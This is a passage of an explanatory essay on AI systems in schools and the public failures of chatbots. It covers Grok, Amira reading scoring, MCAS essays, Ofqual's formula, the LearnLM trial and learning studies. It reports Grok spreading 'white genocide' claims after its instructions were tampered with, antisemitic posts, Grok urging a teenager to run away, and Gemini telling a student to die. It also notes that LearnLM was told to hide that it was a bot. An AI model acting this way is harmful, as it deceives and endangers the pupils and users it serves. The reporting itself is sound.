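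On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated posts. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's instructions.

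This explanation is short and plausible, since an instruction to talk about a subject is an obvious reason for a chatbot to do so. But xAI's statement didn't identify who made the change, a question raised in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an earlier incident in February.

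The second episode came in July, when Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to the surrounding software, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, unexpectedly reactivated discarded instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours, until the company disabled the chatbot.

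xAI then ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, removing parts of the text much as researchers switch off parts of a network. A statement from xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), lists three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together they could do damage that none of them asks for, because a chatbot that matches the tone of a hateful post and tries to be engaging will tend to produce more hate.

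This evidence comes from testing, so it is better than a company's recollection of what it changed, but it doesn't account for the model's role. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a different model given the same lines might only have become ruder. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably also played a role. Czopek also points to a line that xAI added to the public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk gave another reason, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". These accounts are compatible, since the instructions explain why the outburst came on that day and the training must explain why the model could readily produce such material.

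Publishing the instructions gave outsiders something to examine, but it helps only if the chatbot is running on the published version. xAI said that for 16 hours Grok followed instructions that were supposed to be out of use.

### A message that Google did not explain

Some failures get almost no public explanation. In November 2024, CBS News reported that a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan had been using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults. After a series of ordinary answers, Gemini told the student he was a burden on society and asked him to die.

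Google told CBS that large language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this response had broken its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. "Nonsensical" is an odd description of a message that was fluent, hostile and addressed to the reader. Google didn't say what action it had taken, or whether the cause was something in the training text, something in the long conversation before the message or a failed safety filter.

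A single message is the hardest kind of failure to explain from a model's history. OpenAI could withdraw a recent update and measure a change in behaviour across many conversations. If Gemini wrote such a message once in many millions of replies, Google may have had no pattern to trace. The company could reasonably say so, and a parent would learn more from that than from the word "nonsensical".

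### Grok in El Salvador's schools

Five months after the July episode, El Salvador agreed to use Grok as a tutor in its public schools. xAI (2025) announced on 11 December that it would bring the model to more than 5,000 schools and over one million pupils over two years, with lessons that follow the national curriculum and adjust to each child's pace. Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025) described the deal as one of several big bets on technology by President Nayib Bukele, who made bitcoin legal tender in 2021.

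The announcement was vague about safeguards. In the Spanish version, Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, the two partners promise to create frameworks for governance, auditing and safety as they go along. The article also describes Grok as putting objectivity and truthfulness first, but doesn't mention the events of May and July. Bukele called the country a "testbed for innovation".

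The programme is part of a wider school reform that was already under way. It began with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), and aims to reach about 500,000 pupils. In March, the World Bank (2026) approved a programme to support digital teaching in grades 2 to 11. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names Grok, Kira Learning and a company called I Hate Flying Bugs as suppliers of the AI tools.

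On 30 August 2026 Musk wrote on X that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", and Bukele replied that there would be great news within a week (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). The news was a set of test results from a pilot in 171 public schools that had run for just over a year (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). In June pupils there took PISA for Schools, a test that lets individual schools compare themselves with international results. Bukele announced that they had scored about as well in reading, mathematics and science as the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. The programme had already spread to more than 1,000 schools, and Bukele said it would reach the rest within 18 months.

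Critics questioned the comparison, and within days Bukele had accepted much of their criticism. The 1,198 pupils who took the test, about seven per school, do not represent the country. Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026) reports that the government picked schools with suitable buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part, and that Bukele acknowledged a selection effect. Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, adds that Bukele acknowledged the results can't be credited to AI tutors alone, because the same schools also received teacher training, better connections and other support.

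Grok's own contribution is even harder to judge. The pilot began before the agreement with xAI, and the pupils took the test about six months after the agreement, so Grok's use under it can explain at most part of the result. Bukele answers the selection problem by saying that the government can install the same connections and train teachers everywhere. That's partly fair, but willingness is harder to create. Most of the country's schools have yet to join, so the government could still find out what the tutors contribute by choosing at random which schools get them first and comparing those schools with the ones still waiting.

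The programme can be justified without matching Germany. Minero says the tutor can set exercises, repeat an explanation and adapt to a pupil's level, so a child who is stuck doesn't have to wait for the teacher and a quick one can move ahead. In a rural school where no one else can give this individual help, a tutor that makes mistakes may still be better than none.

Objections to the deal are mostly about the choice of Grok. *'Grok' Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, ranked Grok among the worst chatbots available and found that its "kid" mode didn't appear to work. When a user complained about an English teacher, Grok replied that English teachers were trained to "gaslight" pupils and suggested writing a slogan across the next marked essay. It encouraged another user, who posed as a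 teenager, to run away from home. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) raises a more political objection and treats the deal as part of the government's use of AI to promote itself.

Common Sense Media tested the consumer product, but a tutor for schools can have different instructions, stricter filters and a narrower range of subjects. The Grok episodes suggest that such instructions would make a large difference, and show how quickly they can go wrong. The July update took effect at midnight Salvadoran time and lasted until about four in the afternoon, which would have covered an entire school day. If the tutor runs on one set of instructions for the whole country, the audits that El Salvador and xAI have promised will need to cover who can change those instructions and who tests each change before students use it.

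## Machines that score children's reading and writing

Since the 2025-26 school year, New Mexico has required its public schools to test children from kindergarten to second grade with Amira, a program that listens to them read aloud, scores their reading and flags those who may have dyslexia. *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (Robbins, 2026) reports that Idaho also requires Amira and six more states authorise it. The score can determine whether a child gets extra help, so parents have good reason to ask how the program produced it.

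### From a child's voice to a score

An Amira test usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. Depending on their grade, children name letters, split words into sounds, read made-up words and read a passage aloud. Amira Learning's *User Manual New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess & Amira Evaluar* describes how the program turns their responses into a score.

A microphone records the child, and a model called Reading Error Detection compares the sound with the words on the screen. Ordinary speech recognition has to work out what someone said from all the words they might have used. Amira already has the text the child is supposed to read, so it only has to decide whether the child read each word correctly. For this reason, Amira Learning's *Delivering Equity* (2026) says that the program is not speech recognition.

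The company trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of children's speech, and specialists marked the reading errors in over 10,000 hours of children's reading. So the model learned from examples what counts as a misread word. It appears to be a neural network, like nearly all modern speech systems.

The next step is simple arithmetic. If a child reads 60 words in a minute and the model marks 6 as wrong, the score is 54 correct words per minute. The program then combines the task scores into an overall score, using a statistical method that allows for each item's difficulty, and compares the result with the scores of children across the country. It also calculates a dyslexia risk score. A score of 30 or more means "At Risk", which the manual says is a reason for further checks and not a diagnosis.

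### Where errors can enter

The model can mistake an accent for a reading error. Amira Learning told its specialists to ignore consistent speech patterns, such as a Spanish speaker's "h" sound for the letter "j". But the company says the program does not completely discount an accent when it sounds the same as a reading error. If a child sees "jam" and says "ham", the child may have read the word correctly with an accent or confused the letters, and a teacher who knows the child can often tell which.

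Speech difficulties cause similar trouble. The manual's rule of thumb is that Amira can understand any child the teacher can. New Jersey's working group on literacy recommended Amira but warned that it may struggle with accents and complex speech difficulties, according to Chalkbeat's *Newark Public Schools adopts AI literacy screener* (2025). Newark was about to adopt the program and had more than 11,000 pupils learning English.

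Noise and other children's voices can also spoil a recording. When the program has trouble scoring a test, it marks the result "Under Review", and the company's staff may listen to the recording. If they can't score it either, the child takes the test again.

A less obvious source of error is the school's records. The model uses the child's grade level when it scores the reading, so a third grader listed as a first grader may get an inaccurate score. Two children who read a passage identically could also get different scores if they are in different grades.

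Amira Learning says that when a score looks wrong to a teacher, the cause is almost always poor audio, faulty records or a failure to follow the instructions, and that the model itself works properly. That may often be true, but a child still gets the wrong score when classroom noise is the cause.

### How accurate Amira is

In spring 2026, human scorers in a Texas school district marked 1,827 readings containing 301,858 words and agreed with Amira on 96.9% of the words. The company calls the study independent, but its staff ran it with the district, and its chief AI scientist reviewed the results.

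The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because children read most words correctly. Suppose a human scorer finds 50 errors in 1,000 words and Amira also marks 50, but only 35 are the same. Amira has missed 15 errors and marked 15 correct words as wrong, yet the two scorers still agree on 970 words, or 97%. A program that marked every word as correct would agree with the human on 95%.

Researchers use a measure called Cohen's kappa to allow for this:

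```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If both scorers marked 5% of words as errors at random, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, or 90.5%, of the words. Kappa in the example is therefore (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. The average kappa in the Texas study was 0.70, which researchers usually call substantial agreement, so the invented example may be close to the actual scoring in that study.

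Amira is more reliable on a whole passage than on a single word, because the errors it misses and the correct words it marks as errors partly cancel out. In the example, both scorers count 50 errors. On a separate set of recordings, Amira Learning found a correlation of 0.995 between the program's counts of correct words per minute and human counts. But a correlation can't reveal a constant bias. If Amira counted five too few correct words per minute for every English learner, the correlation within that group would still be perfect.

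In Texas, human scorers agreed with Amira on 97.2% of words read by native English speakers and 95.8% of those read by other children. The disagreement rate was therefore 50% higher for the other children (4.2% compared with 2.8%). The company dismisses the gap of 1.4 percentage points as noise. The figures don't show whether the extra disagreements raised or lowered the children's scores. In the company's separate test, agreement was 95.1% both for English learners and overall.

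Amira Learning also points to results in New Mexico, where schools had used a keyboard test from Istation, a company that has since merged with Amira. The table shows the share of pupils who counted as proficient in the middle of each year.

| Pupils | Keyboard test | Amira |
|---|---|---|
| English learners, all grades | 14.7% | 24.6% |
| Other pupils, all grades | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| English learners, kindergarten | 10.4% | 16.7% |
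| Other pupils, kindergarten | 31.4% | 40.3% |

English learners' rate rose from 45% to 61% of the other pupils' rate. The gap shrank from 18.0 percentage points to 15.5, or by about 14%. The company calls this a 36% reduction in the gap, but 36% is how much the ratio rose. In kindergarten, one of the two grades where the company says a bias against accents should be clearest, the gap grew from 21.0 points to 23.6.

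This comparison can't show whether Amira recognizes English learners' speech correctly, because the test changed and the number of pupils in the data fell from about 80,000 to 59,000. The company acknowledges that the comparison doesn't prove the scoring is free of bias.

State reviewers have generally liked Amira. The company cites a review for Georgia that ranked it first among reading screeners and one in Oklahoma that gave it the highest score. But a research review that Chalkbeat describes found that Amira's measure for predicting reading difficulties may miss important aspects of early reading. The California Department of Education's *Amira Overview* warns that its information comes from the publisher. In March 2026 Amira won a contest at Boston University (2026) for AI tools that had preliminary evidence and were ready for rigorous independent evaluation, which seems a fair description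 of Amira's current state.

### The dispute in New Mexico

Most of the protest in 2026 was about privacy, because Amira had recorded thousands of children, often without their parents' knowledge, but some was about accuracy. Los Alamos suspended the program until the state resolved both concerns, and switched to a test that teachers give in person. Santa Fe also suspended it. Jones, a local reporter, writes that campaigners in Albuquerque, which kept the program, presented nearly 800 signatures calling for a halt, partly because of possible bias against non-native speakers. *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment’s future* (Willis, 2026) reports that parents and board members in Las Cruces questioned the program's reliability. An analyst for the state legislature had said in May that it was unclear how the state had vetted the program.

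In late August, 35 lawmakers from both parties wrote to the state's education secretary. They were worried about "model drift", meaning that Amira's behaviour could change after the company trained it on the children's recordings (Romero, 2026, *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*). The education department replied that Amira is not a chatbot or a large language model and does not make teaching decisions.

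The reply is relevant to some fears, since Amira can't flatter a child or make up facts in conversation. But it doesn't answer the lawmakers' question, because retraining can change any model that learns from examples. *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* (Willis, 2026) reports that Amira Learning disputed the concern, and the company says in its equity paper that it tests every new version on different groups of pupils. The state could check this itself by having teachers score a set of recordings, made with parents' permission, and running each new version on the same recordings.

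Albuquerque's officials defended the program by pointing to the district's best reading scores since at least 2021, with 34% of first graders and 39% of second graders proficient. This is weak evidence because the test had changed. A better argument is that young children with reading difficulties need help early. Casap warns in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that blanket bans could deprive them of it. Extra testing after a false alarm does less harm than a missed difficulty, which may set a child back years, so a district that drops Amira needs another screener. By 1 September, 18 of the state's 189 districts and charter schools had chosen one.

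### What a parent can learn about one result

A teacher can open a child's Amira report, read a transcript and play the recording. If Amira marked "jam" as wrong, the teacher can listen to that word and override the score. New Jersey's working group encouraged teachers to do this. Amira Learning's *Amira Data Privacy*, a sheet on the Idaho education department's website, also mentions parents listening to their own child.

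A teacher could therefore tell a parent: "Your daughter read 60 words in a minute, and Amira counted six errors. I listened and agreed with four, so I've changed her score from 54 to 56. Her risk score was above the cut-off, so we'll give her a fuller test. This doesn't mean she has dyslexia." The teacher hasn't explained how the model judged the word "jam", but the parent doesn't need to know, because a person can listen to the same word and decide whether the girl read it correctly.

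The overall scores are harder to check this way. A parent whose child has a risk score of 32 can ask which tasks raised it above 30 and whether the recordings for those tasks were clear.

All of this depends on having the recordings. Albuquerque now deletes them within 48 hours, although the company allows up to 72 hours to settle a doubtful score. Other districts can choose not to save recordings. Both practices protect children's privacy but remove the best evidence about a disputed score. A district could instead let each family choose whether to keep the recording until they have seen the result. If the recording is gone, the simplest remedy is for a teacher to test the child again.

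### The Massachusetts essays

A teacher can check an essay's score by rereading the essay. That is how Massachusetts discovered scoring errors in its 2025 state tests, known as MCAS. In mid-July, while districts could still question preliminary results, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed scores that didn't fit the pupils' essays. A district official reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

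The district told the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated. About 1,400 of some 750,000 essays had wrong scores, or roughly 1 in 540. Cognia had the affected essays rescored and rechecked the scores in randomly chosen batches, and the state says it had resolved the problem by early August. The state also said the errors affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

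The state has attributed the errors only to a "technical issue". Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains how the scoring works in general. People score thousands of essays, and the contractor feeds these into the system and then tests it on more essays that people have scored. The system therefore learns from examples, but so do both neural networks and much simpler programs, and the state doesn't say which kind it uses.

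Computer scoring is older than modern neural networks. In 1966, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade related surface features of writing to human scores, according to *Operational validation evidence for the LanguageCert automated writing scoring system*. ACT (2026), the American testing organisation, describes a typical scoring engine as having separate parts for reading the text, cleaning it up, measuring its features and converting those measurements into a score like a human marker's. A fault in any of these four parts could produce a wrong score. A 0 for an essay worth 6 looks more like a failure to process the essay than a misjudgement of its quality, though this is only a guess. If it is right, the model's inner workings did not cause the error.

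In grades 3 to 8, people also score 10% of the essays as a check. If those essays were chosen at random and the fault was already present, about 140 of the 1,400 bad scores should have been among them. But the sample contains tens of thousands of essays, so 140 large errors would hardly change the average agreement. The check would catch them only if it flagged each large disagreement separately. Such an error would be much easier to catch in grade 10, where both a person and the computer score every essay.

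Other states rely on machines at least as heavily. Government Technology reports that an automated system scored about 90% of the essays by itself in one year of New Jersey's state tests.

### A scorer that anyone can read

A school could avoid much of this mystery by using a formula that everybody understands. Here is an invented one that gives an essay up to 10 points:

```
length   = 1 point for every full 50 words, up to 5
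spelling = 2 points, minus 1 for each misspelled word, never below 0
linking  = 1 point for each different linking word, up to 3
```

A pupil writes a clear 120-word argument with one misspelling and the linking word "because". The pupil then adds 130 words that repeat the same points, starting sentences with "furthermore" and "however".

| Essay | Length | Spelling | Linking words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
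| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Padded | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

A teacher can explain either score completely and faithfully by showing the calculation that produced it, but the formula gives the worse essay more than twice as many points as the better one.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objects mainly to using a second, simpler model to explain a black box. The simpler model can't always match the original, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

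Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. Her example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She counts it as a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. A model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Because the model uses so few inputs, a defendant can also spot a mistake in the record. Rudin proposes that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs as well.

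The invented essay scorer supports part of her case. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it rewards padding. A neural network trained on human scores might learn to reward padding too, since longer essays tend to get higher marks, but nobody could see this by reading its weights. Les Perelman, who used to direct undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that commercial scorers could have such faults. He and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into long, grammatical, nonsensical essays, and scoring engines gave these essays high marks.

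One reply to Rudin is that her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of arrests. She accepts that neural networks have a clear advantage on raw data such as sound and free text. Nobody has written a short list of rules for judging whether a six-year-old has read "jam" correctly. Rudin's proposal also wouldn't require schools to use the invented essay formula, because the formula performs badly.

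The philosopher Alex John London argued, also in 2019, that careful testing can matter more than explanation, as it does for many medicines. His argument is good for a screener that independent researchers have tested on children like those who will use it, but weak when most of the evidence comes from the company that sells it. Another, practical objection to readable models is that pupils can learn exactly how to exploit a published formula.

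It makes sense for Amira to combine a complicated model with simple, public scoring rules. The model may be the only good way to judge each spoken word, but people could check its judgements by listening and then calculate the final score themselves.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Attribution tools keep the complicated scorer and estimate how much each input contributed to a particular score. The most popular is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It starts from a baseline, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. For an essay, it might show that length added 3 points to the score and spelling took away 1, which could alert a school that the scorer rewards padding. But the averages can mislead. Network A outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If both are off and are then switched on one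 at a time, the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0. Each input comes first in one order and second in the other, so SHAP averages +1 and −1 and gives both a contribution of zero, even though switching either one off would change the output. SHAP gives the same result for Network B, which produces the same outputs in a different way, because the calculation depends only on inputs and outputs. The choice of baseline can also change the figures. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a deliberately biased model, and SHAP often failed to reveal that it relied on race.

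### The same essay from a different child

Behavioural tests can reveal some kinds of bias. Researchers give a model the same essay several times, change only the description of the pupil, and compare the results.

In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University asked four language models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3, to write feedback on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. The prompts described the pupil's gender, race or ethnicity, learning needs, achievement or motivation. The researchers then looked for words that appeared unusually often in feedback for pupils described in a particular way. For example, if "powerful" appeared 30 times per 10,000 words of feedback for pupils described as Black and 10 times per 10,000 for other pupils, a statistical test would show whether chance could easily explain the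 difference.

The feedback on identical essays changed in ways that matched stereotypes. When the description identified a pupil by race, language or disability, the models often gave more praise and less substantial criticism, and sometimes assumed that the pupil had limited ability. This is easy to miss because each comment may seem kind, but a pupil who gets only praise doesn't learn how to improve the essay.

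Some differences may be reasonable, since a teacher might well adapt feedback for a child with a learning disability. Changing feedback because of race is much harder to justify. The study measured the wording of the feedback, not marks or how much pupils learned, and the models it tested are now old.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 score identical passages with different descriptions of the writer. The scores did not differ significantly between pupils described as Black and as White, but they did when the descriptions only implied the pupil's race. A company that tested only the explicit labels might have concluded that its product was fair.

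A school can repeat this kind of test on its own marking program. It should use a fresh session each time, because Warr and colleagues found that bias was more likely to appear when the description changed within a single chat. It also needs to have the program mark each essay many times with each description, since a language model can give different marks to the same essay by chance. The test can't detect bias that depends on clues in the writing itself, because the writing stays the same when the description changes.

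Amira's developers could run a similar test by scoring one recording several times, each time with a different grade level in the child's record. That would show how much grade level affects the score. Accent is harder to test because nobody can change it without changing the recording.

### England's published formula

In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to award A-level grades, which largely decide university places. No neural network was involved. Teachers ranked their pupils in each subject, and the formula set how many could get each grade. Apart from some adjustments, it was:

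```
share of pupils with a grade = C + r × (q − p)
```

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. Ofqual used pupils' results in earlier exams to predict the share for this year's group, q, and for the previous groups, p. The fraction of pupils with such results is r. Suppose 10% of a school's pupils usually got an A, the predictions were 20% for this year's group and 15% for previous ones, and 80% of pupils had earlier results. The share is then 10 + 0.8 × (20 − 15) = 14%, so seven pupils in a group of 50 got an A. These were the first seven in the teachers' ranking if no one got the higher grade of A*.

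Ofqual published the method in a report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day pupils received their grades. A pupil ranked eighth could learn exactly why she had a B. The school had seven As to give and her teachers had ranked seven pupils above her, so the explanation did not depend on an examiner reading her work.

The formula lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. It also favoured small classes. Ofqual used the teachers' grades for these classes because statistics are unreliable for a handful of pupils, and the teachers' grades were usually higher than the formula's. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 in comprehensive schools.

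Ofqual overruled teachers because their proposed grades would have raised the national share of A and A* from about 25% to about 38%, which would have been unfair to pupils from other years. The formula kept the national results close to normal, as Ofqual had intended. But the method had been published, so pupils could see exactly how it worked, and many protested because it judged them by how others at their school had done. On 17 August the government abandoned the formula and gave pupils either the teachers' grade or the formula's, whichever was higher.

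## An AI maths tutor tested in British classrooms

LearnLM, a language model that Google trained for teaching, is harder to explain than the formula used by England's exam regulator, which lasted only four days even though the regulator could explain every grade it gave. Nobody can say how LearnLM arrives at a particular message to a pupil, but a trial in five British secondary schools measured how often its messages were wrong and how pupils did after reading them.

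### How the trial worked

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, describes the trial, which ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. The 165 pupils were aged 13 to 15 and already used Eedi's maths website in class for an hour a week. The site sets multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, each matching a common misunderstanding.

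The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint after a wrong answer and 74 to chat with a tutor instead. The website randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or one supervising LearnLM.

Random assignment lets researchers judge the tutor without understanding how it works. If only chance decides who gets which kind of help, a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the help.

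LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. It was instructed to ask short guiding questions and not give the answer away. Seventeen experienced teachers supervised it and could send each draft unchanged, edit it or replace it. Pupils knew that their tutors might use AI, but not in which chats, and the model was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. The trial therefore doesn't show how pupils respond to a tutor they know is a machine.

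### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The teachers sent 74.4% of them unchanged and altered only one or two characters in another 2%, usually to delete an emoji. They made larger changes to the other drafts, about 850 in all, most often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Other edits made a message clearer or warmer.

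The researchers found no harmful messages and five with factual errors, or about 1 in 720. One draft accepted 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, when the correct answer is 3. Three got a detail of the exercise or the pupil's answer wrong, such as saying that a pupil had chosen "certain" instead of "impossible". The fifth had the Chinese word for "triangle" in the middle of an English sentence, and the teacher deleted the word. Researchers needed a new tool and a search of the training data to explain a similar fault, in which Claude sometimes replied in Russian.

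The true error rate may be higher, because the review behind these figures covered only the drafts that teachers had changed. It would have missed any wrong message that a teacher approved without noticing the error. Google and Eedi also have a commercial interest in the result, though they published all five errors in full.

### How pupils did on the next problem

The table shows the share of pupils who answered correctly after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

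| Help after a mistake | Same question again | Any later question in the unit | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the most informative, because the pupils had to solve a new kind of problem without help. Those who had talked to LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had talked to a human tutor alone. Under the researchers' statistical model, there was a 95% probability that the true difference lay between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), and a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

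A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. The comparison used 376 chats with a human tutor alone and 328 with LearnLM:

```
standard error = √(0.607 × 0.393 / 376 + 0.662 × 0.338 / 328) ≈ 0.036
```

The interval extends about two standard errors, or 7 points, on each side of 5.5, which is close to the published range. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many chats.

The trial is therefore good evidence that supervised LearnLM was not much worse than a human tutor, but only suggestive evidence that it was better. Its advantage over written hints was clearer, at 10.1 points with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4.

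The model's advantage over human tutors, if it is real, may not be due entirely to its teaching. In a small simulation after the trial, supervised chats lasted 5.1 minutes on average and human ones 3.9, so pupils may have had more tutoring with the model. But some teachers said they had picked up better questions from LearnLM. If they used those questions in their own chats, the trial would have understated the model's advantage.

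All of these results come from questions pupils answered on the same day, so they don't show what anyone remembered a month later. In *Launched*, Eedi calls its findings "signposts, not conclusions", which is about right.

### Without a teacher checking

A teacher checked every message in the trial before it reached a pupil. The LearnLM Team estimate that a supervised chat costs about 86p, compared with £1 for a human tutor alone. Less than half a penny of the 86p goes on the model, and nearly all the rest is the teacher's pay. A school that wants cheap tutoring therefore has a strong reason to remove the teacher, but the trial did not test LearnLM without one.

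Without teachers checking its drafts, LearnLM would have sent pupils all the ones that teachers rewrote. Few contained errors, but a 14-year-old may give up on the tutor if it keeps asking questions about an answer they already have right. Several teachers saw pupils start to give up for this reason.

The result is also weak evidence about younger children, who may struggle to read or type the messages. Between 2% and 11% of pupils at the five schools spoke English as an additional language, below the national average, so the trial provides little evidence about classes with many such pupils. It also does not show that LearnLM could teach history or literature, where it would have no list of right answers and known misunderstandings to work from.

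### What a clean record can rule out

No harmful messages in 3,617 sounds close to proof of safety, but a simple calculation shows how much risk is still possible. Suppose each message has the same small probability p of containing a serious error, and that errors occur independently. The probability that n messages in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p is the value at which a run that clean would happen only 5% of the time:

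```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. So 3,000 clean messages are consistent with an error rate as high as about one in 1,000, and the trial's 3,617 with a rate as high as about one in 1,200.

To see what that means for a school, one needs to know how many messages pupils receive. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils who used Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the nonprofit Khan Academy. They averaged 1.7 chats a week, with about four pupil messages in each. If the tutor replies to every message, a school with 1,000 such pupils and a 36-week year gets:

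```
1.7 × 4 × 1,000 × 36 ≈ 245,000 tutor messages
```

At one in 1,200, about 200 of the school's messages a year would be harmful. The true number could well be zero, but the trial was too small to rule out 200. To show with the same confidence that the school should expect no more than one a year, someone would have to check about 735,000 messages, or three years of its traffic, and find no harmful ones. Factual errors are easier to estimate. At the trial's rate of five in 3,617, the school would get about 340 messages a year with factual errors if no teacher checked them.

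The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because messages in the same chat are not independent. If a chat goes wrong, several of its messages may be bad. The trial covered only around 450 chats, at about eight messages each, so the upper limit per chat is 3 ÷ 450, or one in 150.

The formula also holds only if future messages resemble those in the trial. If no pupil mentioned self-harm in those seven weeks, the clean record is no evidence of how LearnLM would reply to one who did. A supplier can test this by writing such messages itself. It also receives messages from many schools, so it could establish a much lower limit than any one school could, provided somebody checks the messages.

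### Better practice and a worse exam

Even a tutor that never makes a mistake can leave pupils worse off. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) showed how in an experiment with about 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

The pupils practised maths in four 90-minute sessions and then took an exam without AI. One group practised without AI. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers.

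During practice, pupils using the GPT Base chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than pupils without AI, and those using the GPT Tutor chatbot solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. If pupils without AI had solved 30 of 100 problems, for example, the other groups would have solved about 44 and 68.

In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss but did not clearly outperform the pupils without AI, even though it had been far ahead during practice. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils had relied on GPT Base for answers instead of learning to solve the problems.

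Pupils' practice scores would have badly misled a school that used them to judge either chatbot. Checking the messages for errors wouldn't have helped either, because even a correct answer can harm learning if it saves the pupil from having to think. This is a different problem from sycophancy, where the tutor accepts a pupil's mistake. GPT-4 is now an old model, but pupils could be even more tempted to rely on a newer one that gets more answers right.

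Ordinary chatbots don't always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who had been allowed to use chatbots scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI a week later. The gains lasted for students who had mainly asked for explanations but faded for those who had mainly asked for a draft. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them could explain that contrast. But it fits the Turkish result, and suggests that how pupils use an AI tutor may matter as well as whether they use one.

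### Few good studies and mixed results

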